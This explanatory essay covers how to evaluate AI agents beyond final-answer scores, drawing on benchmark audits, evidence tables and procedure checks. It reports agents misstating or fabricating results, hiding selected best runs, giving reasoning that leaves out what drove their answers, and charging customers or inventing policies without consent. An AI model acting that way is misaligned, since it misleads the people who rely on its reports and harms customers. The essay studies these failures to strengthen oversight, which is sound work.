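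The maintainers accepted each change or asked for revisions, much as they normally would, without knowing whether a person or a model had written it. They didn't have the automatic checks that usually accompany a review, but METR told them the changes had passed a grader. METR also asked them to overlook missing tests, because nobody had told the agents to write any.

METR mixed in 47 human-written changes that the projects had accepted years before, and the maintainers accepted only 68% of them. Standards may have risen since then, and reviewers differ in taste, so an evaluator cannot treat every rejection as proof of bad work. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, which turns a rate of 34%, for example, into a score of 50%. After this adjustment, the maintainers' scores were still about 24 points below the automated grader's on average, with a standard error of 2.7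 points, compared with 35 points before it. METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the changes that pass the tests, even allowing for noise, so a pass here meant a lower chance of acceptable work than the 70% in the worked example.

The adjustment is reasonable, but it assumes that maintainers reject good code from agents as often as good code from people. Some maintainers may also have recognised the human changes, which were already part of their projects. In that case, the true baseline is below 68% and the gap is smaller than 24 points.

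Maintainers gave three main reasons for rejecting code that had passed. Some changes did not fix the reported bug, some broke other parts of the program, and some were poor code, for instance because they were verbose or ignored the project's conventions. If the task was only to fix the bug without causing damage, only the first two are false accepts, but poor code also matters to someone who has to maintain the program. The mix of reasons also changed over time, and the improvement from Claude 4 Opus to Claude 4.5 Sonnet came mostly from better code quality.

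To check whether maintainers were rejecting good fixes over minor problems, METR also counted any change that a maintainer rated as more than 80% of the way to acceptance. About 85% of the human changes met this lower bar, but the models' adjusted scores were still roughly half their scores from the automated grader.

METR does not claim that the models were incapable of acceptable work, and thinks better instructions could fix many of the rejected changes. The agents had one attempt and no chance to revise, whereas a human contributor normally gets comments and tries again. The study covers one benchmark and one agent setup, and its newest model, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, is now more than a year old. The gap showed some sign of growing by about 10 points a year, but that trend mostly disappears when the analysis includes only models that led the field at their release.

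Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) provides newer evidence on the same problem. Open-source maintainers wrote the grading criteria for its tasks, and a solution that fails an essential criterion scores zero. Claude Opus 5.5 came first with 45.5%, ahead of GPT-6 Astra with 42.8%. These scores are not acceptance rates, so they cannot be compared with METR's. Cognition also sells a coding agent, and it deliberately made the tasks harder than in the previous version. Even so, the results suggest that current agents still miss requirements that maintainers care about and ordinary tests leave out.

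### Tests that reject sound work

Tests can also require things the task description doesn't mention. In one SWE-bench Verified task, the agent must make a diagram tool read Python's type hints, which are notes on what kind of data a variable holds. The hidden tests import a function called `get_annotation`, the name the original programmer chose. The description never mentions that name, so a correct solution that calls its function something else crashes the tests and fails. In another task, the description covers one bug in a mathematics library, but the tests check the fixes for three.

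OpenAI's February audit covered 138 of the 500 tasks, chosen because its o3 model had not solved them consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each task. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, including tests that required unstated details (35.5%) and tests that checked for features the description had left out (18.8%). At least 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark, are therefore seriously flawed.

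Eight months earlier, *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025) had estimated a relatively low error rate of 5% to 10%. Brand and Denain inspected 40 of the tasks that all five leading agents failed, judged 14 of them invalid, and extrapolated from that sample. METR's maintainers reviewed changes the grader had rejected for 27 issues and found only one issue where it had rejected a valid fix.

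These results are compatible because they cover different kinds of failures. METR sampled failures from a range of models, including fairly weak ones, which usually fail because their code is wrong. OpenAI examined tasks that a strong model kept failing, and a broken test is a likely reason. As agents improve, they solve more of the sound tasks, so broken tasks make up a growing share of their failures. A test with few false rejects among weak agents can therefore be a poor way to compare two strong ones.

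OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, then audited it and withdrew the recommendation. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents investigated the flagged tasks and a researcher made the final decision on each. Five engineers also reviewed each flagged task separately. The agent-assisted review judged 200 tasks broken (27.4% of the public tasks), and the engineers judged 249 broken (34.1%). The engineers were more than twice as likely as the agent-assisted review to say that a task's main flaw was tests that let incomplete work pass. A separate audit of the full set, quoted in *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, rated 15% to 24% of the tasks unsolvable.

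By then, the best models were passing 80.3% of SWE-Bench Pro. If about 30% of the tasks are broken, even a model that solved every sound task would have gotten at least 10 of those percentage points from broken ones. Some of those passes would come from tests that are too easy, and others perhaps from memorized solutions. A difference of a few points between two leading models on such a benchmark therefore means very little.

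*Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) proposes the rule "no leaderboard without an audit trail" for anyone who publishes scores. Publishers would have to release their audit results, the unstated requirements in their tests, their checks for leaked answers, and a second score on any cleaner subset of tasks. Buyers could use the second score to see whether an agent keeps its lead when the broken tasks are removed.

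### Wrong reference answers

Sometimes the answer key is wrong. Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, asked physicists to review six well-known physics benchmarks, each in their own subfield. On the three benchmarks that draw on textbooks and existing exams, the physicists examined 152 questions on which GPT-5.6-Sol had been marked wrong on every attempt. The model was at fault in four. In the rest, the question was defective, the reference answer was wrong, or the grading program had failed to recognise a correct answer. One grading program gave no credit for a rope tension of P/(3√6) because the key had the equivalent √6P/18.

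The corrected scores are much higher, but some of the increases need careful interpretation. On the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, a broad test of expert knowledge, GPT-5.6-Sol rose from 47.3% to 78.7% after the reviewers cut the set from 202 questions to 116. That is about 96 correct answers before the cut and 91 after, so the score rose because the reviewers removed questions the model had failed. Removing defective questions is proper, but the reviewers looked for defects only where the model had failed every time, so a defective question on which its answer was marked correct would have stayed in.

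The result for CMT-Benchmark, which covers the physics of solids and other condensed matter, is more convincing. The reviewers repaired 29 questions and kept 49 of the original 50, and the model's score still rose from 61.0% to 87.2%.

Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *TheoPhysEval*, designed a physics test to avoid most of these problems. They collected 50 research calculations from specialists, each of which would typically take a world expert about a day or less. The specialists had worked out the answers but not published them, and the answers had to be easy to verify and hard to guess. Where the natural answer was a formula, the researchers usually supplied values for the quantities in it and asked for a number. For example, one question is about how fast hypothetical particles called axions turn into light, and the required answer is the rate at two specific masses. This avoids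 the rope-tension problem, since two ways of writing the same formula give the same number.

GPT-6 Astra, working with web search and code, solved 49 of the 50 at an average cost of under $3. The researchers initially marked several more of its answers wrong, but then went back to the physicists who had contributed those problems and found subtle errors in their solutions. In each case, the corrected solution agreed with the agent's answer. The one problem it failed, which no agent solved, was to find an equation that produces a given curve. The researchers admit that this problem involves some play on the wording.

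The test also exposed bad methods without anyone grading the steps. One problem adapts a published calculation about black holes from five dimensions to four. Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3 found the paper, used its five-dimensional formulas unchanged, and got the wrong number. A serious mistake is unlikely to produce the right number when the answer is this specific.

TheoPhysEval has its own limits. Each agent attempted the full set only once per setup, so a difference of one or two problems could be due to chance. Two questions didn't specify a convention, so the researchers had to widen the answer key. Some contributors had used AI tools to solve their problems and may have leaked an answer that way. Rechecking only the answers that disagree with the key can raise an agent's score but not lower it. An evaluator who does this should also recheck a few that match, in case the agent and the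 expert made the same mistake.

### When the final answer is enough

An evaluator can rely on the final answer alone when four conditions hold.

A final-answer score is enough only if the specification is complete, meaning that the task and the test cover everything the user cares about. A TheoPhysEval problem comes close, because the physicist wants the number the problem asks for. Specifications for code changes usually fall short, because maintainers also care whether they will be able to read the code next year.

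A final-answer score is enough only if the answer is hard to reach without doing the work. If an investor asks an agent for a company's revenue growth as a whole percentage, and the plausible answers span 20 points, a guess has a one in 21 chance of being right. Asking for one decimal place lowers that chance to one in 201 and takes the investor no extra work. The agent could also copy the answer from a blog post. The investor can prevent this by choosing companies whose reports are too new for bloggers to have covered, such as those published last week.

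The test must reliably pass sound work and fail unsound work. To check this, the evaluator should run it on known good work, known bad work and an empty submission, then have an expert review some real passes and fails. How reliable the test must be depends on the agent. A test that wrongly passes 40% of unsound work may be good enough for an agent that is nearly always right.

Finally, a final-answer score is enough only if the agent can't do harm on the way to the answer. An agent that calculates in a sealed-off environment can do little damage, but one with access to a live customer database can reach the correct final state by breaking the company's rules, as agents on τ-bench sometimes do. Zhu and colleagues advise checking the parts of the database that should have stayed the same as well as those that should have changed. That would catch a deleted booking but miss an email that sent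 a customer's details to a stranger.

The investor's 400 growth figures can meet all four conditions if the agent has read-only access to the filings and someone has checked the answer key. The ten-page memo on whether to buy the company doesn't meet the first, so the investor will need the agent to provide evidence as well as a conclusion.

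## Specifying the evidence an agent must hand over

If an agent hands over only a finished memo, the checker has to find every source again. The investor can avoid much of that work by deciding, before the run starts, what evidence must come with the memo.

### What to ask for

A full log of the run is not enough by itself. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) argues that logs record which searches an agent ran and which files it opened, but not which passage supports which sentence. It proposes that agents store those links, each with a label such as "supports" or "contradicts", and keep an excerpt and the retrieval time for each source. A checker could then start from any sentence in the report and follow the links to the passage behind it.

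For a ten-page memo, a table can hold the same information. The investor should ask for:

- the exact passage, data or calculation behind each claim, with a page or line number
- the version and date of each source, with a saved copy
- every test or calculation the agent ran, with its unedited output
- the assumptions behind each estimate
- a short account of what the agent tried that failed
- a list of what the agent did not check

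Failed attempts matter because the best result from 20 tries looks better than it is. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which research agents repeated nearly the same experiment many times and submitted the best result for each dataset. The agents mentioned this only in passing or not at all, and most of the claimed improvement disappeared once the selection was undone. The list of unchecked items helps the checker find omissions. If the agent states that it searched federal court records but not state ones, the checker knows that a missing lawsuit might be in the state records.

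Such a statement can be short. *Copying along Arithmetic Progressions Cannot Simulate Interleaving with Polylogarithmic Loss* (2026) is a mathematics paper whose proofs AI agents found and wrote. Its two-paragraph statement explains which parts a computer has checked, which cited results it has not checked, and where the computer's version differs in form from the text. It also says that the human author's work included reading the main text in full and checking the main formal definitions.

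### A memo with one wrong number

The table below applies the list to six claims from an invented memo. Its verdicts come from *CompareDR* (2026), a benchmark for research reports. If the checker cannot obtain a source, *CompareDR* treats it as insufficient material, not as a contradiction. Operating margin is the share of revenue left after the costs of running the business.

| Claim in the memo | Evidence from the agent | What the checker finds | Verdict |
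|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue grew 12% in 2025 | 2024 report, p. 41: $500 million; 2025 report, p. 43: $560 million; script | Both figures match and the script returns 12% | Supported |
| The operating margin was 9% in 2025 | A results file containing "operating margin 9.0%" | 9% is the 2024 margin ($45 million / $500 million); for 2025 it is 7% ($39.2 million / $560 million) | Contradicted |
| The company faces no major lawsuit | Saved search of federal courts, 1 December 2026; state courts not searched | The search gives the same result, but state courts remain open | Partial |
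| Revenue will reach $605 million in 2026 | Spreadsheet that assumes 8% growth | The arithmetic is right, but nothing supports the 8% | Partial |
| The main rival is raising prices | Link to a trade magazine | The article is behind a paywall and the agent saved no excerpt | Insufficient material |
| Customers rarely leave | None | Nothing to open | Not cited |

The margin claim fails, but it would pass an automatic check that only looks for the number in the agent's files, because 9.0% does appear there. Alfaqeeh and colleagues found that current agents often make this kind of mistake. They hand-labelled 256 numbers from 18 agent-written papers in *Into the Unknown* (2026), a benchmark in which agents carry out and write up follow-ups to published research. No agent's paper in the benchmark met the standard that scientists had set. The researchers found 53 results without proper support,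 and 47 of those were real values from the agent's files that belonged to a different experiment, measure or run. One paper gave 1.57 as the overhead of a quantum-computing method, when the matching entry in the files was a running time of 1.57 seconds.

Simply searching the files for each number accepted 87% to 95% of the unsupported numbers. Alfaqeeh and colleagues built a stricter program that compares the words around a number in the paper with the labels in the results file. It also tests whether slightly different numbers would fit just as well. The program certified 85 numbers, and 78 of them were correctly sourced. But it certified only about a quarter of the results, and most of the rest were correctly sourced too, so an evaluator should treat an uncertified number as unchecked, not as false. A program like this could catch the 9% margin only if the agent labels its results by year,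 which the investor can also require.

### Ranking evidence by the trust it needs

Evidence is more useful to a sceptical reader when it leaves less to take on trust.

| Evidence | What the checker still has to trust |
|---|---|
| The agent's own account | That the agent describes its work accurately and leaves out nothing important |
| A citation | That the source is reliable and, until somebody opens it, that it supports the claim |
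| A log kept by the surrounding system | That the log is complete and nobody has altered it |
| A calculation anyone can rerun | That the input data are right and the code does what the memo describes |
| A formal proof checked by a program | That the checking program works and the formal statement has the intended meaning |

This ranking orders kinds of evidence by how much trust they require, not by how useful they are. No formal proof can settle whether a rival will cut its prices, and a good citation may be the best evidence available. For each claim, the investor should ask for the kind of evidence that requires the least trust, among the kinds the claim allows.

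### The agent's own account

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, but that text can leave out things that influenced the answer. Anthropic tested this in 2025, in work it summarised under the title *Reasoning models don't always say what they think*. Researchers added hints to multiple-choice questions and looked at the cases where a hint changed the model's answer. Young (2026) reports in *Lie to Me* that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of those cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%.

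Both models are now old. Young ran a similar test on 12 open-weight models and found acknowledgement rates from 39.7% to 89.9%. A newer DeepSeek model had the highest rate, so low rates are not inevitable. The figures depend on how researchers decide what counts as an acknowledgement. Three methods applied to the same cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

Agents may be harder to monitor this way than chatbots, because much of their information arrives through tools. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) gave 15 open-weight models questions on which people disagree, such as a county vote on resettling Afghan refugees, along with signs of the user's views. The signs were either in the user's message or in a tool result, such as a set of emails. All 15 models were less likely to state that they had tailored an answer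 to the user's views when those views came from the tool result. The gap ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. Instructing the models to attribute relevant information to its source narrowed the gap for only seven.

A model's reasoning can also omit an influence that nobody planted as a hint. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) had models from 2025 judge pairs of loan applications that differed in one detail. In one pair, a single sentence about the applicant's religion changed Claude Sonnet 4's decision. The model never cited religion in its reasoning, but treated the same debt-to-income ratio as a fatal problem in one case and as acceptable in the other. Across 2,500 applications, it approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, and it cited religion in only 12.4% of the responses where the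 decision flipped.

None of these studies covers today's leading closed models, so the percentages may not hold for them. But an evaluator can test an agent's explanation by changing the supposed cause and running the agent again. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, automated such tests for about $1 to $2 per investigation. In one, the model Gemma 3 misread a line of code that picks a random number, giving its range as 2 to 9 when it was 2 to 11. The researchers suspected that the names "max" and "min" had misled the model. When they changed the names to "a" and "b", the error fell from 26 of 30 responses to one. Similarly, if an agent read a bank's "buy" rating while researching a memo that recommends buying, the investor can remove the rating, run the agent several more times and see whether the recommendation changes.

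### Citations that do not support the claim

A citation lets the checker read the source instead of relying on the agent's account of it. The source must exist, support the claim and be reliable. Invented sources get the most attention, especially in court filings, but a real source can also fail to support the claim. In *OpenBioRQ* (2026), a biomedical test, only 37% of 4,649 citations to real papers fully supported the claim.

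*DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) put 303 questions to nine public search and research systems in August 2025. It split each answer into statements and used an AI model to judge which of the listed sources supported each one. Among the deep research agents, which search the web and write long reports with citations, 40% to 80% of citations supported their statements. The share of relevant statements that none of the listed sources supported ranged from 12.5% for GPT-5 to 97.5% for Perplexity. The AI judge agreed only moderately with human raters, and the products have changed since, so the wide spread is more informative than any single score. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites a test from this year on which the best system still scored only 65% for citation quality.

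Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, traced where the errors enter in three open-source systems in which several agents pass notes to one another before a lead agent writes the report. In NVIDIA's AI-Q, 3.8% of the passages that the search agent copied word for word were faulty. Its summaries of several pages at once had a problem in 62% of sampled sentences, and the notes another agent wrote from those summaries had one in 71%. The problems included missing citations as well as invented facts. Telling the lead agent not to use uncited information and giving it the copied passages instead of the notes raised the share of claims with proper support by 5%. This is a good reason to require exact excerpts, which also save the checker from searching a long document.

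Audits also contain errors. *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (2026) warns that a checker who reads only the beginning of each source will report several times more unsupported claims than there are. In the same study, a pass mark set to catch 90% of easy citation errors caught only 37% of harder ones. An audit's error rate is therefore hard to interpret without a description of how the auditors checked.

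A citation can also support a claim that is false. The blog agent's link would pass every audit described here even if the blogger had made up the 12% figure, because the post does give that figure. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey, found no benchmark that checks every step from the claim, through the citation and the cited passage, to the reliability of the source. The investor can partly address this problem by requiring financial figures to come from company filings.

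### Records the agent cannot change

An agent that keeps its own log can leave out a failed test or describe one it never ran. Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Text*, point out that a research agent can usually change both its report and its code, deliberately or by mistake. In one of the 96 agent-written research projects they audited, the agent had typed results into the code instead of computing them. SWE-Lancer had a similar weakness because its tests could be replaced.

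The software around the agent should therefore write the log during the run and store it where the agent has no permission to edit or delete anything. If an outside buyer will rely on the log, someone other than the agent's vendor should hold a copy, because the vendor has an interest in the result too.

An independent log is useful even when the agent doesn't intend to mislead anyone. In *Into the Unknown*, one paper reported 400 rounds of training when the records showed 320, and another reported ten repeats of an experiment that had run nine times. Nobody could have caught these discrepancies from the papers alone.

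CAS, a provider of scientific information services, suggests another reason to rely on tool calls before written reasoning: a call affects what the agent can do next. But a log can list every call and still be uninformative. An entry showing that the agent ran `analysis.py` is of little use unless the log also keeps the version of the file that ran.

### Calculations anyone can rerun

A script that recomputes the memo's figures lets the checker ignore how the agent got them, but the script has to come with its data. Shen and colleagues started with 188 agent-written projects and set aside 92 as impossible to check, 79 of them because a dataset or trained model was missing. In one project they kept, the file that should have contained a trained model was a web page. The rest of the code still ran and gave a score of 30.66 instead of the reported 32.24. The researchers recorded the check as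 blocked and did not count the reported score as wrong.

Reproducing a result does not prove that its description is right. Of the 96 projects the team could audit, 33 reproduced their reported results, but eight of those had code that did not match the written claims. One report attributed an improvement to one statistical technique, but the code used another. For the investor's memo, the equivalent would be a script that correctly calculates 12% growth, but in orders instead of revenue. Somebody has to read the script to catch this kind of error, which is a good reason to require a short script.

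Software tests are rerunnable evidence too, and the same caution applies when the agent writes them. *Agentic Verification* (Osmani, 2026) notes that an agent tends to choose examples that succeed under its own understanding of the task, so a misunderstanding can end up in both the code and the test. Osmani recommends tests that go through the whole program as a real user would, for example by signing up and buying something. Another option is to state a rule that must always hold, such as that an account balance never goes below zero, and have a tool try thousands of inputs to break it. If a person writes the rule, the agent's misunderstanding can't affect it.

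### Formal proofs and what they leave to people

Many of OpenAI's 372 families of results came with proofs in Lean. In Lean, the author writes the theorem as a precise statement and its proof as code, and a small program called the kernel rejects the proof unless every step follows from the axioms, the definitions and earlier results. The check is the same whether a person or an AI wrote the proof, and no other evidence gives as much confidence for the effort of checking it.

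Reading the formal statement takes care, because a tiny change can alter its meaning. These two statements are both about prime numbers:

- `∀ n : ℕ, ∃ p : ℕ, p > n ∧ Nat.Prime p`
- `∃ n : ℕ, ∃ p : ℕ, p > n ∧ Nat.Prime p`

The upper statement means that every whole number has a larger prime, so the primes never run out. The lower one means only that at least one whole number has a larger prime, which is true because 3 is a prime larger than 2. They differ by one symbol, and Lean will accept a correct proof of either. *FaithSieve* (2026) lists other ways a translation into Lean can go wrong, such as dropping an assumption, reversing an implication or weakening the conclusion.

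AI reviewers can miss these mistakes. *AI4SLT* (2026), which describes building a Lean library for the theory of machine learning, reports three wrong statements that survived several rounds of AI review. The agent kept leaving gaps in the proofs and proposing ever larger rewrites until a person found counterexamples to the statements. The paper recommends that a person review every statement before an agent tries to prove it. The checker should also confirm that the finished proof contains no `sorry`, the word that marks a gap in Lean, and uses no unexpected axioms.

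A Lean proof doesn't show that the written proof accompanying it is correct, either. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026) describes a user who gave ChatGPT an incorrect proof of a true theorem and asked for a Lean version. ChatGPT returned a different, correct proof. The Lean version is enough for someone who only wants to know whether the theorem is true, but not for someone who plans to reuse the written argument.

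Lean code can also be hard to learn from. The Lean proof behind *Almost all primes are partially regular* (2026) is about 3,500 lines long, with more than 1,000 on one classical result, and the mathematicians had to work out the ideas from the code before they could explain them. Mathematicians had already raised this difficulty in November 2025, in a thread about Emily Riehl's proposal to require formal verification of AI-written proofs (*Discussion*, Buzzard, Rute and colleagues, 2025). Terence Tao supported a mixed approach, with authors formalising only the most intricate part of an argument. Timothy Chow worried that a rule most people find too hard to follow would encourage them to hide their use of AI. Lean proofs have since become much easier to produce, which weakens Chow's objection for mathematics, but it still applies in fields where good evidence is hard to produce.

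### Paperwork and the checker's time

Evidence requirements can produce paperwork that persuades people without informing them. Engineers have long made this complaint about safety cases, documents arguing that a system is safe enough to use. Research agents provide examples too. In the DeepTRACE audit, You.com's deep research agent listed an average of 57 sources per answer but left two thirds uncited, which Narayanan Venkit and colleagues think gives a false impression of validation. Alfaqeeh and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5.5 did well with the benchmark's AI judge, which looked at a few headline numbers per paper, although their own program could certify only 14% of its numbers. They suspect that the headline numbers were right and many of the others were hard to trace. If so, a reader who checked only the headline numbers would trust the rest too much.

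The objection is right about the volume of evidence, but not about evidence in general. Rasheed and colleagues propose measuring how many minutes an expert needs to verify each claim, as well as the shares of claims with a complete trail, citations that hold up, and source conflicts that the report discloses. An evaluator can also test a requirement by planting mistakes, giving one group of checkers the evidence table and another only the memo, and comparing their results and times. If the table doesn't help, it isn't worth requiring.

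Suppose the $300 check of the investor's memo takes three hours and covers 40 factual claims. If the agent supplies an exact page and excerpt for each claim, and this saves two minutes per claim, the check takes 80 minutes less and costs about $167. Even if preparing the table raises the agent's cost from $4 to $10, the cost per accepted memo falls from $507 to about $294. But if the checker must also spend two hours reading a complete log, the check takes longer than it did without any evidence.

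| Requirement | Effect on the checker's time |
|---|---|
| Exact passage and page beside each claim | Lowers it, because the checker doesn't have to search |
| Saved, dated copies of sources | Lowers it, because links break and pages change |
| One short script for all the figures | Lowers it, because one run checks all the arithmetic |
| List of assumptions and unchecked items | Usually lowers it, by directing attention to the weak points |
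| Every source the agent opened | Adds to it, because most of them support nothing in the memo |
| The agent's full written reasoning | Adds to it, and may omit what drove the answer |
| Complete log and all failed attempts | Adds a lot if the checker must read everything |

Mathematicians disagree about how much of the last kind to publish. Chow argued in the same thread that recording every blind alley makes a proof harder to follow, and Niels Voss compared publishing every conversation with a chatbot to publishing one's search history. But Tao had found an AI system's intermediate attempts in some ways more interesting than its final results. The investor can satisfy both sides by storing the complete log and including in the memo only a count of the failed attempts and a line on why they failed. The checker can then open the log when a claim looks wrong.

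## Checking the trace against the required procedure

Page references and excerpts let a checker test a memo's claims, but they don't show whether the agent had permission to do what it did. This rarely matters when an agent only reads company filings, but an agent that can charge a customer's gift card or send out medical records could reach the right end state through actions nobody agreed to. To catch this, an evaluator has to compare the trace with the procedure the agent should have followed.

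### The method in four steps

1. Write down what the agent must do and must not do. The rules come from company policy, the law and the user's own instructions.
2. Sort the agent's actions into reading (looking up a booking), changing (cancelling it) and communicating (telling the customer about it).
3. Compare each action with the rules and with what the tools returned.
4. Decide which violations void a success and which only lower the score.

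The sorting in step 2 comes from Procedure-Aware Evaluation, a method that Cao, Driouich and Thomas set out in *Beyond Task Completion* (2026). For step 3, they use four consistency checks.

| Check | Question |
|---|---|
| Policy compliance | Did the agent's actions follow the rules? |
| Policy faithfulness | Did it describe the rules correctly? |
| Execution consistency | Did its account of its actions match the log? |
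| Data faithfulness | Did it report the tool results correctly? |

Three of the checks cover what the agent says, which an audit of tool calls alone would miss. In one run, a customer with a delayed flight falsely claimed to be a Gold member of the airline's loyalty scheme. GPT-5 looked up the profile, which listed a regular membership, and then transferred the customer to a human colleague with a note that began "Gold member". The agent had made the right tool call and left the database unchanged, so it got full marks on τ-bench. But the colleague might well have relied on the note and paid Gold-level compensation.

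### A $69 upgrade that cost $209

In another run, a customer played by an AI model asks Mistral-Large-3 to upgrade a basic-economy ticket from Newark to Chicago, put it in a different passenger's name and add three bags.

| What the agent does | Kind | Comparison | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looks up the customer's profile and four bookings | Reading | It needs them to find the right booking | Fine |
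| Quotes $69 for the upgrade, based on an "estimated" new fare of $200 | Communicating | It had not looked up the economy fare | Fails data faithfulness |
| Upgrades the ticket, which takes $209 from a gift card | Changing | The customer had agreed to $69 | Fails policy compliance |
| Reports that the upgrade cost $209 | Communicating | The tool result gives the same figure | Fine |
| Adds three free bags and changes the passenger | Changing | The customer said yes to each | Fine |

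τ-bench passed this run because the final booking was correct. An agent that quoted $209 and waited for a yes would have left the same database behind, so only the conversation shows that the customer never agreed to the price.

For step 4, Cao and colleagues calculate a gated score. They multiply task success by the four checks and by two more, intent adherence (did the agent respect the customer's stated wishes?) and question fulfilment (did it answer the customer's questions?). Each factor is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail:

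gated score = task success × policy compliance × policy faithfulness × execution consistency × data faithfulness × intent adherence × question fulfilment

The upgrade also fails intent adherence, so its score is 1 × 0 × 1 × 1 × 0 × 0 × 1 = 0. A single failed check would also have made the score 0.

The researchers also fault the agent for giving the original price as $131, because the booking showed a payment of $161. This criticism may be too harsh, although the charge still lacked consent. The new fare was $340, and the system charged $209, which is exactly $340 minus $131. The system apparently started from $131 as well, and the other $30 may have paid for something besides the fare.

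### Results on τ-bench

The gated score lowered the success rates of all three models that Cao and colleagues tested. Newer models have since replaced all three.

| Model | Retail success | Retail, gated | Airline success | Airline, gated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.44 |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 0.61 | 0.27 | 0.48 | 0.30 |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 0.68 | 0.16 | 0.40 | 0.09 |

Corrupt successes made up about 27% of GPT-5's successes and as many as 78% of Mistral's. In retail, Mistral beat Kimi on task success but fell behind it on the gated score, so a shop choosing on task success alone would have picked the model that broke more rules. Consistency fell even further. GPT-5 completed 58% of the retail tasks on all four attempts, but only 24% on all four without a violation.

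The models also failed in different ways. GPT-5 often took actions that the policy didn't permit, or promised actions it never carried out. Kimi mostly failed by misstating the rules, and once invented a 48-hour window for free cancellation. Mistral tended to get data wrong, such as by giving a flight number that no search had returned.

GPT-5 did most of the judging, including of its own runs, so the researchers read all 131 airline successes that it had flagged as corrupt and confirmed 124 (95%). This suggests that false alarms were rare, but it doesn't show how many violations the judge missed in the runs it passed.

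The hand check contains at least one error. It marks GPT-5 as correct for telling a customer that she couldn't add insurance after booking, but marks nearly the same statement by Mistral, to the same customer, as a false claim about policy. Mistral broke other rules in that run, so the total is probably still right, but the error shows that even people who know the rules well can apply them inconsistently.

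### How common corrupt success is

More recent models have the same problem. *BABA-Bench* (Vasudevan, Mehta and Sweeney, 2026) turns 47 real patient-advocacy cases into simulations. In one, the agent has to find out which insurer pays for a patient's walker, get a prescription and order it. As the agent takes each action, a program checks that the agent has the necessary permission, has confirmed the facts it relies on, and isn't doing anything on a list of prohibited actions.

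Fourteen models reached all the required outcomes in 921 of 1,974 runs, but they broke a rule in 254 of those 921 (28%). The most common problem, in 164 runs, was a missing permission, usually the patient's consent. Claude Opus 5 reached the outcomes in 81.6% of its runs and Grok 4.6 in 66.0%, but each did so without breaking a rule in 52.5%.

When the researchers gave two of the models a pre-verified route, the share of runs passing every check rose from 29.8% to 91.5% for one and from 44.0% to 97.2% for the other. These models could follow a sound procedure once they had one, so writing the procedure down can help the agent as well as the evaluator.

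Corrupt success can also be rare. *Policy-Verified Self-Training* (2026) examined airline tasks from τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, and found violations in only 1 of 152 successful runs in one batch and 10 of 189 in another. τ²-bench compares the final database with the expected one, so an agent that makes a forbidden change usually fails the task. On AgentDojo, a benchmark that includes banking tasks, the agent broke a rule in 71 of 570 successful runs.

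The rate therefore depends heavily on which rules the end-state test already enforces. Cao and colleagues found many more corrupt successes partly because they also checked what the agents told customers, which the database does not record. Before adding process evaluation, an evaluator should cross out the rules whose violation would already cause the task to fail.

### Checklists for research work

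A customer-service agent usually has a written policy, but a research agent often doesn't, so someone has to write the procedure for each task. Gritta and colleagues wrote procedures for 20 research questions, 15 from the GAIA benchmark and five new, with 133 yes-or-no items in total. The new questions included the Formula 1 question, on which the agent with the highest compliance score got the answer wrong.

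They kept the items as independent as they could, so an agent that opens the wrong page early can still earn credit for sound work later. They also gave more weight to tool use than to reasoning. Without the weights, the GPT-4.1 agent that added up the points without a tool would have scored 92 instead of 84. The weights are up to whoever knows the risks of the job.

On the five new questions, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini had almost identical compliance scores (79.8 and 79.6), but GPT-4.1 answered four correctly and GPT-4.1-mini answered three. Gritta and colleagues recommend closely examining runs where compliance and accuracy disagree. The agent may have taken a shortcut, the checklist may be wrong, or the agent may have found a good route that the checklist omits.

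A high compliance score means little if the agent failed the task. *ANCHOR* (2026), which tests coding agents, notes that an agent can satisfy a prohibition by doing nothing, and that it automatically satisfies a rule like "if you change X, also update Y" when it never changes X. Compliance on completed tasks is more informative. One coding agent using Claude Opus 4.8 completed 43.6% of the tasks but passed the whole checklist on only 19.0%, so it violated at least one item on more than half of the tasks it completed.

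### Searching thousands of logs

A checklist can't cover every way an agent might misbehave, so evaluators also search logs for problems they didn't anticipate. For *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) ran agents 21,730 times across nine benchmarks, which cost about $40,000. They then used an AI model to search 2,184 of the transcripts for specific kinds of behaviour.

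On AssistantBench, which tests web research, the search flagged 67% of the failed runs and 45% of the successful runs for violating an instruction. In one of the failed runs, the agent stated that a bar had wheelchair access without checking any source. In eight cases, agents came across the benchmark's answers online. At least two of these agents did not use them, so an evaluator who sees an agent find the answers still has to read on to check whether it used them.

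In the simulated customer-service runs, one agent charged $2,010 to the wrong payment method for a customer with a $1,000 budget, and another refunded $200 when the rules allowed $100. Both agents used τ-bench's official example file, which contained questions from the test. Kapoor and colleagues discovered this overlap only by searching the logs, after spending $1,000 on the runs. They then threw out the scores.

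People rechecked samples of the flags and confirmed 87% to 100% of them. As with the τ-bench hand check, the researchers did not measure how much the search had missed, because that would have required reading long transcripts in full.

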